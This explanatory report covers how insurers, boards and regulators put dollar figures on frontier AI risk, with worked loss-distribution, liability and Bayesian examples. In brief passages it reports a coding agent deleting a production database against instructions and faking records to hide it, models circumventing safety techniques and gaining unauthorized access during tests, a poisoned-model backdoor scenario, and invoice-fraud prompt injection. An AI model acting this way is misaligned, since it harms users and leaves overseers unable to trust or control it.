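# Putting a Dollar Figure on Frontier AI Risk for Insurers and Company Boards

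## Loss distributions and who asks for them

Putting a dollar figure on frontier AI risk means expressing the harm that the most capable AI systems might do as possible dollar losses, each with a probability. Insurers routinely do this for fire, windstorm and shipping. The practice is new for AI, and people who work on it disagree about how much to trust the results.

"Frontier AI" has no single definition. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by a group from insurers, universities and AI companies, uses the term for general-purpose models and systems no more than about a year behind the best on broad tests of capability. General-purpose models and systems can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. Under this definition, what counts as frontier changes as the technology improves. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025)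 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that stays fixed unless the law is amended.

At the low end of severity, deployed systems make mistakes and their owners pay for them. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. Replit's coding agent, told to make no changes, deleted a customer's production database and created about 4,000 fake records to hide the deletion. Trout and colleagues, who collect these cases, think the upper end of severity is rising, because plaintiffs were bringing wrongful death suits by 2025.

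Misuse differs because the person causing the harm intends it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. For scale, Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion.

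A third source of loss is a defect in a foundation model, one of the large general models on which other firms build their products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the enterprise market for access to these models, so a defect in one could affect thousands of businesses at once. The final source is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

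Lawmakers and insurers use different thresholds for catastrophe. In California's law, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers use the term for losses from roughly the hundreds of millions of dollars upward. Their report reserves "societal-scale" for losses above about $50 billion, which it describes as all but uninsurable by private markets.

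### From single losses to a yearly total

A loss distribution states how probable each size of loss is over a set period, usually a year. Actuaries, the statisticians of insurance, generally build one from two parts: frequency, meaning how often loss events happen, and severity, meaning how large each one is. If N is the number of events in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on are their costs, the year's total is

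S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Both the number of terms and the size of each term are random. The usual version, which the teaching text *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials* sets out, assumes that the individual losses are independent draws from one distribution and that frequency and severity do not influence each other. The average then follows in two steps. In a year with exactly n events the expected total is n times the mean severity. Averaging over all the values n might take gives

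E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

or frequency times mean severity. This is the expected annual loss.

Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), gives a hypothetical example. An insurer holds 10,000 cyber policies, and each year about 2% of the policyholders suffer a contained incident costing $250,000 on average. The insurer therefore expects about 200 claims and $50 million in losses a year, against $150 million of premium. If the incidents are independent, the number of claims will fall between about 160 and 240 in nearly every year, so the insurer can plan for them.

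If instead all 10,000 policyholders suffer an incident together in one year out of fifty, and none do in the other forty-nine, the average is still 200 claims and $50 million a year, but the bad year costs $2.5 billion. The formula for the mean still works because it doesn't assume that claims are independent, but everything a solvent insurer would want to know about bad years depends on whether they are.

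Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply the same sum to frontier AI in *Dark Speculation*, assuming that events arrive at random around a steady average rate (a Poisson process). They point out that even this simple model needs a distribution of severities, which nobody can write down without some idea of what could go wrong.

### Three invented events

Suppose that at most one of three things happens in any year. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

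| Event | Chance in a year | Loss | Contribution to the average | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly error | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | 0.9% |
| Large incident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | 9.0% |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | 90.1% |
| **Any of the three** | **11.01%** | | **$111 million** | **100%** |

The expected annual loss is $111 million, although no single year produces that exact loss. In 89 years out of 100 the loss is zero, and when an event does occur, it is a $10 million error more than nine times in ten. The compound formula gives the same expected loss by multiplying 0.1101 events a year by a mean severity of about $1.008 billion. That mean is a hundred times the size of the typical event because the trillion-dollar case raises it.

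Insurers hold capital to cover bad years, so they look at losses larger than the average. The 1-in-200 loss is the smallest amount that the year's total has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. In the example, the chance of losing more than $10 million is 1.01%, which is above that limit, and the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 0.01%, which is below it. The 1-in-200 loss is therefore $1 billion, and it does not reflect the event that makes up 90% of the average.

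The 1-in-200 loss would stay at $1 billion even if the catastrophe cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion. It would also stay there if the $1 trillion catastrophe were fifty times likelier, at 0.5% a year, although the expected annual loss would rise to about $5 billion. Other measures do reflect the tail, the rare and very large losses at the far end of the distribution. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss across the worst 0.5% of years, which is about $21 billion for the original distribution. That distribution therefore has an expected annual loss of $111 million, a 1-in-200 loss of $1 billion and a conditional value at risk of about $21 billion, all correctly calculated.

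### What each user needs a number for

An underwriter needs to set a premium, and Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for it. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure (how much the customer uses AI), adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the danger of many claims at once, then divides by one minus the profit margin. Its core is an expected loss, and whatever the insurer charges above that is the load. The underwriter's expected loss is seldom the $111 million above, because a policy pays only up to its limit. With a limit of $50 million, the three events contribute $1 million, $500,000 and $5,000 to the expected payment. A trillion-dollar catastrophe therefore barely affects the price of one policy, which is part of why an insurer can sell that policy without an opinion about the extreme end of the loss distribution.

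The reinsurer must be more cautious, because it backs many such policies and one event may trigger all of them. It needs to know how much capital to hold. Under Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, as published in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, insurers and reinsurers must hold capital that corresponds to value at risk at 99.5% confidence over one year. This is the 1-in-200 basis. The article covers "all quantifiable risks", which is hard to apply to AI because people often dispute whether an AI risk is quantifiable.

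For a developer's board the useful number is a difference: how much would a given safeguard reduce the loss? Imagine two safeguards, each costing $5 million a year. One halves the chance of the trillion-dollar event. The other cuts the chance of the billion-dollar event from 1% to 0.4%. The first lowers the expected annual loss by $50 million and leaves the 1-in-200 loss exactly where it was. The second lowers the expected annual loss by only $6 million, yet it brings the 1-in-200 loss down from $1 billion to $10 million. A board that can afford one of them will choose differently depending on which summary its advisers put in front of it. (The calculation also counts the whole trillion as if it were the developer's to lose, which it plainly is not.)

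Developers face outside demands as well. California requires those with revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a frontier model, but does not require probabilities or dollar amounts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code's examples of an acceptable risk estimate include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, as well as verbal grades such as "moderate" or "critical", but finds little guidance on how to produce or present such a range. Investors who read a prospectus such as Anthropic's also have an interest in risk estimates.

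Companies must also decide how much cover to buy. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI could not obtain as much insurance as its potential litigation might require, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement of 2025 shows that a loss of the size in the table's second row is plausible, although copyright is far from the harms that worry safety researchers.

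A customer's board has the narrowest problem, which is deciding whether to let an AI agent issue refunds or change software. It can compare the expected cost of errors with the savings. If the company has $200 million of capital, a $1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss would both wipe out its shareholders' investment. The board therefore wants to know the probability of ruin, 1.01% in the example. It also wants some assurance about what its existing policies cover now that some insurers exclude AI. Many boards are making the decision without either. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption because they were worried about errors and malfunctions.

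Governments are the last to pay and may pay the most. Carpenter and colleagues argue that governments will need to know the whole distribution of losses if those losses fall on the public, through compensation or failed infrastructure.

### Risk, uncertainty and events nobody has listed

So far this section has taken the probabilities as given. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that cases where probabilities are available differ in kind from cases where they are not. Gen Re illustrates the difference with two urns of 20 marbles, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn is clear and holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones. Betting on amber here is a case of risk, because the chance of drawing it is 1 in 20 and the bet therefore has a fair price. The other urn is frosted glass, and any number of its marbles might be amber. The same bet on this urn is a case of Knightian uncertainty,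 because one can list the outcomes, amber or blue, but has no evidence for how likely each is.

Gen Re applies both urns to the cyber book described above. The clear urn represents the 200 ordinary claims a year. The other represents a scenario in which 4,000 of the 10,000 policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker poisons the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer's records contain such an event. Gen Re can calculate the maximum insured loss, which is $8 billion for 4,000 policies with limits of $2 million each. It declines to calculate an expected loss because, although a pricing model would produce a figure, that figure would rest on an assumption about a distribution that nobody has estimated.

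Statisticians in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti treat probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold even about an urn whose contents are hidden. Someone forced to bet on the color of the next ball will name odds. This view is right, and it explains why experts can give a probability for almost any event described to them. But their odds can still disagree, and an insurer that prices on belief has no record of past years to check that belief against.

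Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI presents a harder problem than Knight's. They observe that doctors may not know how likely a new medicine is to cause liver damage, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With frontier AI, nobody has thought of some of the relevant events. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those known to God alone. An expert can attach odds to an imagined event but not to one that nobody has described, because the standard mathematics of probability requires a describable set of outcomes.

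In the three-event example, the costly error is close to ordinary risk, or will be once enough companies have reported enough errors. The catastrophe is at best a case of Knightian uncertainty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic and existential risks as coming mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure. The expected annual loss is $21 million if the 0.01% in the bottom row is ten times too high, and $1.011 billion if it is ten times too low. The table also leaves out any event its inventor did not think of. A fourth event with a chance of one in 100,000 and a loss of $10 trillion would add $100 million to the expected annual loss.

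Even if someone can estimate the figure well enough to use it, having it may not lead to better decisions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that even crude estimates of future catastrophic costs could help, because frontier AI firms have reasons to play those costs down. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A rough number might therefore help, but one that looks precise might be worse than admitting that the figure is unknown.

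## Whose loss the figure counts

The expected annual loss of $111 million in the three-event example includes harm to anyone, anywhere. A court would count the part for which the developer is legally liable, an insurer would count the part it must pay, and the developer's shareholders would count the amount the company itself stands to lose. "AI loss" can mean any of these four amounts.

To compare these, suppose that one developer, worth $50 billion, causes all three events and is liable for all the harm. Its insurance policy has a limit of $300 million, about what the Financial Times reported OpenAI had arranged in 2025. The last column does not account for anything the developer recovers from its insurer or anyone else.

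| Contribution to expected annual loss | Harm to everyone | Legal liability | Insurer's payment | Company's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly error | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Large incident | $10 million | $10 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | $100 million | $100 million | $0.03 million | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$111 million** | **$111 million** | **about $4 million** | **$16 million** |

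The columns overlap, so adding them together would count some dollars twice. The company's figure is so much lower than the public's because the owners of a limited company can lose only what they have invested. A trillion-dollar judgment would take the whole $50 billion and leave the victims with about $950 billion in uncompensated losses. Weighted by probability, those uncompensated losses come to $95 million a year, or 86% of the expected harm.

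The first two columns match only because the example assumes full liability. In practice, plaintiffs must prove who caused their loss, and Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If courts awarded half of each loss, legal liability would fall to $55.5 million and the company's own figure to $10.5 million. The catastrophe would still contribute $5 million to the company's figure, because the company would go bankrupt whether it owed half a trillion dollars or a trillion.

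Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and eliminates the trillion-dollar event. It saves the public $100 million a year, for a net gain of $70 million. It saves the company only $5 million a year, so buying it leaves shareholders $25 million a year worse off. It saves the insurer $30,000 a year. A board that counts only its shareholders' money will reject the safeguard, even if it agrees with the public about every probability in the table.

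### The judgment-proof defendant

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard economic analysis. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat that liability as if it were $30,000, because someone else bears the other $70,000.

In Shavell's model a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would cause harm L, society does best when the company minimizes

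x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, a risk-neutral company with assets y smaller than L minimizes something else:

x + p(x) × y

More spending on care benefits society until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. The company stops earlier, when one more dollar saves it only one dollar of expected payments. In the three-event example, y is 5% of L, so preventing a dollar of expected catastrophe loss saves the company five cents. Shavell adds that the company may enter a business it should stay out of. His example is an electric utility that has only a hundred million dollars to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

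Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so taking enough care removes its liability. Suppose courts decide that the $30 million safeguard is all that due care requires. Installing it would then save a company worth $50 billion its whole $16 million liability, compared with a saving of $5 million under strict liability. Both savings are less than the safeguard's cost. But the safeguard would pay for itself at any company worth more than $190 billion under negligence, and only at one worth more than $300 billion under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing which safeguards a careful developer would have installed, and they may not know in a field this new.

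Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. Safeguards at an AI company cost money, and the spending reduces the assets that victims might later claim. This hardly matters for the developer in the example, since $30 million is 0.06% of its value, but it could matter for a start-up that spends a large part of its capital on safety.

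Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to insure. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the developer, full cover for the trillion-dollar event would cost at least $100 million a year, before any load, but would spare shareholders an expected loss of only $5 million a year. So if a developer buys a small policy, that is poor evidence that it thinks the risk is small.

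One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 instead of $100. This works only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same however the customer behaves, and the customer has less reason to be careful than before. The state could instead bar companies whose assets fall below some minimum, but this would also exclude companies whose activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause, and a minimum high enough to cover a trillion-dollar event would exclude almost every company.

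Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes mandatory insurance for frontier developers alongside liability that is strict, exclusive to the developer and capped. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for American accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). If insurers would offer at most $300 million, such a cap would cut legal liability in the example from $111 million to about $4 million. The proposal therefore relies on insurers' inspections and conditions to improve safety more than the lost liability would have. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, thinks they can do this.

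In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making an AI model's provider liable, in addition to the businesses that build on it, can raise or lower investment in safety. The extra liability raises safety investment directly, but it also makes each unit of output more expensive, so the businesses sell less and the return on investing in safety falls. Which effect is larger depends on how accident costs behave.

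Some developers may now be too large for the example's cap to matter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) listed Anthropic among three American companies that could go public in 2026 at more than $1 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would bear the full $111 million in the example, so it would pay $30 million for the safeguard. The cap would matter again if the loss were $10 trillion, roughly the scale of the COVID-19 losses mentioned earlier, because the same company would count only a tenth of the harm.

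Market value also overstates what victims could collect. It rests largely on future sales, which a catastrophe might end. Shareholders would then lose that value, and victims could claim only what remained. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. In a bankruptcy, the suppliers would have claims too, and secured lenders generally collect before accident victims do. A high valuation can therefore give a company good reason to be careful and still leave most of its victims uncompensated.

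### Shareholders and directors

Legislatures chose to limit shareholders' losses. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship, and suggests extending it to new legal entities, "A-corps", through which AI agents would act. The paper points to existing doctrines that expose owners to liability when their companies cause harm, in response to the worry that owners would use A-corps to escape it. It also argues that making the owner pay has no deterrent effect when no human could practicably have prevented the harm. But the victim of such an accident could then claim only against whatever assets the A-corp held.

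Diversified shareholders have more reason to want safeguards, because an AI catastrophe would also damage many of the other companies they own. Suppose $400 billion of the trillion-dollar loss fell on other listed companies. Investors who held the whole market, for example through an index fund, would then lose $450 billion, counting the developer's own value and ignoring what the other companies could recover. Eliminating the risk would be worth $45 million a year to them, so they would want the $30 million safeguard, while an investor who held only the developer's shares would not.

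Diversified investors may lack the votes to insist on it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that its co-founders organized will hold a share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on matters put to stockholders generally but no economic rights.

In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts there rarely overrule decisions that directors make in good faith and on reasonable information. A board would probably win in court whether it bought the safeguard, citing the company's long-term interests, or declined it, citing the $25 million.

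Delaware is stricter with boards that make no effort to monitor risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's directors would be unwise to lack such a system for catastrophic risks, though the case doesn't require them to state those risks in dollars. Directors are also forbidden to knowingly break the law, even if the expected fine is smaller than the profit. But shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The suits therefore make directors pay attention to the company's own losses, which in the example are $16 million of the $111 million.

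### Reputation, regulation and a public-benefit charter

Boards might still consider more than their shareholders' liability. An accident drives away customers and staff, a regulator can intervene, and some developers have charters that commit them to the public good.

Counting reputational damage raises the company's figure, but for the billion-dollar incident rather than the catastrophe. Suppose customers left after the billion-dollar incident, bringing the company's loss to $5 billion. The incident would then account for $50 million a year of the company's loss, five times the harm to the public, and the company's total would rise from $16 million to $56 million. The catastrophe would still contribute $5 million, because the company would already lose everything it has. The $30 million safeguard would look no better than before, and the board would have a new reason to spend on preventing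 mid-sized scandals.

Reputation also disciplines a company best when the people harmed are its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that market forces provide too little discipline for catastrophes that don't involve a company's product. It adds that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, would damage the reputation of the whole industry. The developer that caused the accident would bear only part of that damage, because careful competitors would bear some too.

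Unlike liability, regulation can force a company to adopt the safeguard whatever the company is worth. Shavell lists direct regulation and criminal penalties among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, but warns that how well regulation works depends on what the regulator knows. Fines are less promising. California's frontier AI law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which would not persuade the board in the example to spend $30 million.

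A public-benefit charter changes which losses a board may count. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. Such a board could openly buy the safeguard for the public's benefit. The net cost of $25 million a year is 0.05% of the value of a $50 billion company, so the effect on shareholders would be small.

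The charter allows that choice more than it requires it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the public has no claim if the directors weigh its interests badly. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

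The stronger evidence for the reply is that the people who run these companies have motives that shareholder losses do not measure. Directors have consciences, and human extinction would kill them and their families. These motives may well lead a board to buy safeguards that the company's own cost-benefit analysis does not justify. But they compete with commercial pressure, and an outsider cannot tell from the company's risk figure how strong they are.

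### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the prospectus's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The second-longest risk section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to the quantum computing company Quantinuum, so length alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. The content of Anthropic's section is more unusual, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a filing of this kind.

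Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges people inside it share the concern. Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Mills notes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, which is closer to the first two rows of the table. In one case a model collected credentials, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

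Anthropic says that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also doubts insurers' expertise. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

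The prospectus also describes more ordinary exposures. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit, and the rising cost of insurance for directors and officers. Insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An uncapped indemnity increases the company's legal liability, but shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth.

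The passages on catastrophe quoted in these reports contain no probabilities or dollar amounts. Nolan reports Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but this is the chief executive's personal view, and she does not attribute it to the filing. As she gives it, the estimate has no time period and covers AI from any developer, so it can't be used in the table as Anthropic's annual probability.

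The rules for such filings help explain the gap. American securities law requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, but not to estimate each one. Accounting rules require a company to record a pending loss when it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Investors therefore receive a precise figure for a copyright settlement, which meets both conditions, but only a written description of a hypothetical catastrophe, which would be a larger loss but meets neither.

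Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and points to a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The register includes people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and Kenyan workers who labeled traumatic content. Neither case involved an Anthropic product, so they are weak evidence that this filing omitted something. The general complaint is right, though, and the omission can be large. In the three-event example, a prospectus could state the company's $16 million loss exactly and still leave out the other $95 million.

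### How a company computes its own figure

Many companies that put a dollar figure on technology risk use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). Jack Jones, a security executive, developed it in the 2000s for cyber risk, and The Open Group, a standards body, publishes a version. Companies with few claims can use it to build the previous section's frequency and severity model from estimates.

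The analyst begins with a specific scenario. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers' invoices, and fraudsters send it documents with hidden instructions to change the bank details. FAIR splits frequency into the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The analyst expects between 10 and 30 attempts a year, most likely 20, and thinks 2.5% will succeed, which makes one loss every two years on average.

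Loss magnitude also has two parts. Primary losses, such as stolen money and staff time spent on the response, follow directly from the event. Here they range from $50,000 to $500,000, with $200,000 most likely. Secondary losses arise when outsiders react, for example when a supplier sues, a regulator imposes a fine or customers leave. The analyst thinks secondary losses follow one successful attempt in ten and come to between $1 million and $15 million, with $5 million most likely.

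A common way to turn such a range into a distribution is the PERT formula, which gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme. The mean primary loss is then $225,000 and the mean secondary loss is $6 million. The expected annual loss is

0.5 × ($225,000 + 0.1 × $6 million) = $412,500

Software then simulates many thousands of years. For each year it draws a number of successful frauds and a cost for each, then adds up the costs. Sorting the yearly totals gives a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. With these inputs, the company has about a 39% chance of losing something in a year, a 5% chance of losing more than $1 million, and almost no chance of losing more than $16 million. The board can compare this curve with what the agent saves in wages, and can rerun the simulation to see what a second human approval would be worth.

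The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has published an AI version called FAIR-AIR. It keeps the arithmetic and adds guidance on AI scenarios, such as employees pasting confidential data into unapproved chatbots, models the company builds or hosts itself, and attackers using AI. The guidance is useful because an analyst trained on cyberattacks might look only for an attacker, while an AI system can cause a loss without being attacked, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

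Neither version counts harm to outsiders for its own sake. A FAIR analysis treats such harm as a secondary loss, counted only to the extent that it comes back to the company as a fine, a judgment or lost business. If the invoice agent leaked suppliers' bank details and the suppliers never learned where the thieves had got them, the suppliers' losses would add nothing to the curve. The method is still reasonable for its purpose, since a board needs to know what its own company might lose.

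The catastrophe row is harder to handle. If an analyst enters the full trillion dollars as a possible judgment, the expected annual loss comes to $111 million, even though the company can lose only $16 million on average. Capping the loss at the company's value gives the right figure for shareholders but omits the harm beyond bankruptcy. A board with duties to the public could ask for both figures and compare them.

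## Estimating from past losses when there are almost none

The analyst in the invoice-fraud example supplied ranges because the company had few claims of its own. An actuary with plenty of claims fits the distributions to them instead. For frequency, the actuary usually chooses a standard distribution, such as the Poisson, and finds the rate that makes the observed number of claims most probable. For severity, the actuary does the same with a skewed distribution such as the lognormal, in which most claims are small and a few are very large. Before fitting either, the actuary restates old claims at today's prices and adds an allowance for losses that have happened but nobody has reported yet.

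Estimating from past losses works well when there are enough claims. If the 10,000 cyber policies in Gen Re's example produced 200 claims in one year, the estimated annual claim rate would be 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

A new kind of policy has fewer claims. Suppose an insurer has covered 200 companies' chatbots for one year and paid four claims, a rate of 2%, while its older policies for software errors run at 1%. The four claims may be bad luck, since a true rate of 1% would produce at least that many in about one year out of seven. Actuaries handle this with credibility weighting, which blends the new group's own rate with the rate of a wider class:

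estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

n is the number of policy-years observed, and k is the size of the chance variation in one policy's yearly result relative to the real differences between groups. If groups like this one typically differ from 1% by about 0.4 percentage points, k is about 600, Z is 0.25 and the blended rate is 1.25%. After three more years with the same number of customers, Z would be 0.57, so the insurer would rely more on its own claims than on the old class.

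Credibility weighting relies mainly on losses from a class of similar risks until the new risk has a long record of its own. For AI, that record is short and contains no catastrophes, and people disagree about which risks are similar.

### Four years without a catastrophe

The trillion-dollar event in the three-event example has not happened in the four years since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If such events arrive at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/T. For four years, that is 0.75 events a year.

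Even if trillion-dollar catastrophes happened at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of having seen none so far. Lowering the upper bound to the 0.01% a year assumed in the three-event example would take about 30,000 years without an event.

Counting in smaller units doesn't help. Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years, which lowers the bound to 0.15 per developer-year, but across five developers that is still 0.75 per year. The calculation also ignores near misses, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts as zero, the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

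An upper bound is not an estimate, and an insurer or a board needs an estimate. Bayesian statistics provides one by combining the record with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate beforehand. For event rates the convenient choice is a Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. It behaves like an earlier record of a events in b years. After T more years with n events, the estimated rate is

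(a + n) / (b + T)

or a/(b + T) if nothing has happened. The table applies four priors to the same four years.

| Prior (a, b) | Estimated events a year | Expected annual loss from a $1 trillion event | The same, had one event occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | $250 billion | $500 billion |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | $125 billion | $375 billion |
| (0.5, 500) | 0.001 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
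| (0.5, 5,000) | 0.0001 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |

Statisticians commonly use the prior (0.5, 0) when they want the data to count for as much as possible. The prior (0.5, 500) adds a belief equivalent to having seen half an event in 500 years. Switching from the first to the second cuts the expected loss from $125 billion a year to about $1 billion on the same evidence. The two priors with b = 0, either of which an analyst might defend as neutral, give estimates that differ by a factor of two.

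When b is large, the four years of data barely change the estimate. Under (0.5, 500), they lower it by less than 1%, and the credibility formula would give them a weight of 4/504. The last row gives $100 million a year, the same amount the three-event example assigned to its catastrophe, so anyone who finds that example reasonable already holds beliefs about as strong as 5,000 years of experience.

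### Choosing a reference class

To defend b = 500, an analyst has to say where the 500 years come from, and the natural answer is a set of similar past cases. But one event belongs to many such sets. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says the reference class problem arises because an event may be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. If an AI agent leaks a hospital's records, an actuary could classify the loss as a cyberattack, a professional error or a defective product, and each class has its own rate.

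People usually raise the reference class problem against the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that it also affects the rival views, including the view that they are degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a belief does not solve the problem, because one must still decide which facts should constrain the belief. A Bayesian who picks the prior (0.5, 500) has therefore chosen a reference class, even if only implicitly.

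The problem is milder for common losses. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps mitigate it, although statistical tools still cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer of several thousand customer-service chatbots could group them by industry, by model or by the size of refund they can approve, and keep whichever grouping best predicted the next year's claims. Insurers cannot run that test for a catastrophe that has not happened.

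Five classes come up as candidates for frontier AI.

| Class | What it shares with frontier AI | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | The same attackers, software and often the same policies | Nearly all claims come from contained incidents |
| Nuclear accidents | Few operators, rare and severe failures, heavy public concern | Reactors change slowly and nobody can copy one in seconds |
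| Pandemics | Harm that spreads worldwide and sustains itself | Natural outbreaks involve no attacker and no developer |
| Product liability | One defect repeated in every copy sold | Claims cover only what victims can prove, sometimes decades later |
| Industrial disasters | Complex systems that companies run under commercial pressure | Most of the damage stays near the site |

Cyber insurance has the best data. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) expected the insurer to receive around 700 cyber claims in 2025 and found that insured ransomware losses had fallen that year because customers were detecting attacks earlier. These figures help insurers price the risk of a chatbot exposing customer data, but are much less useful for pricing the risk that thousands of companies rely on one compromised model, since 700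 separate claims a year contain almost no information about 4,000 simultaneous ones.

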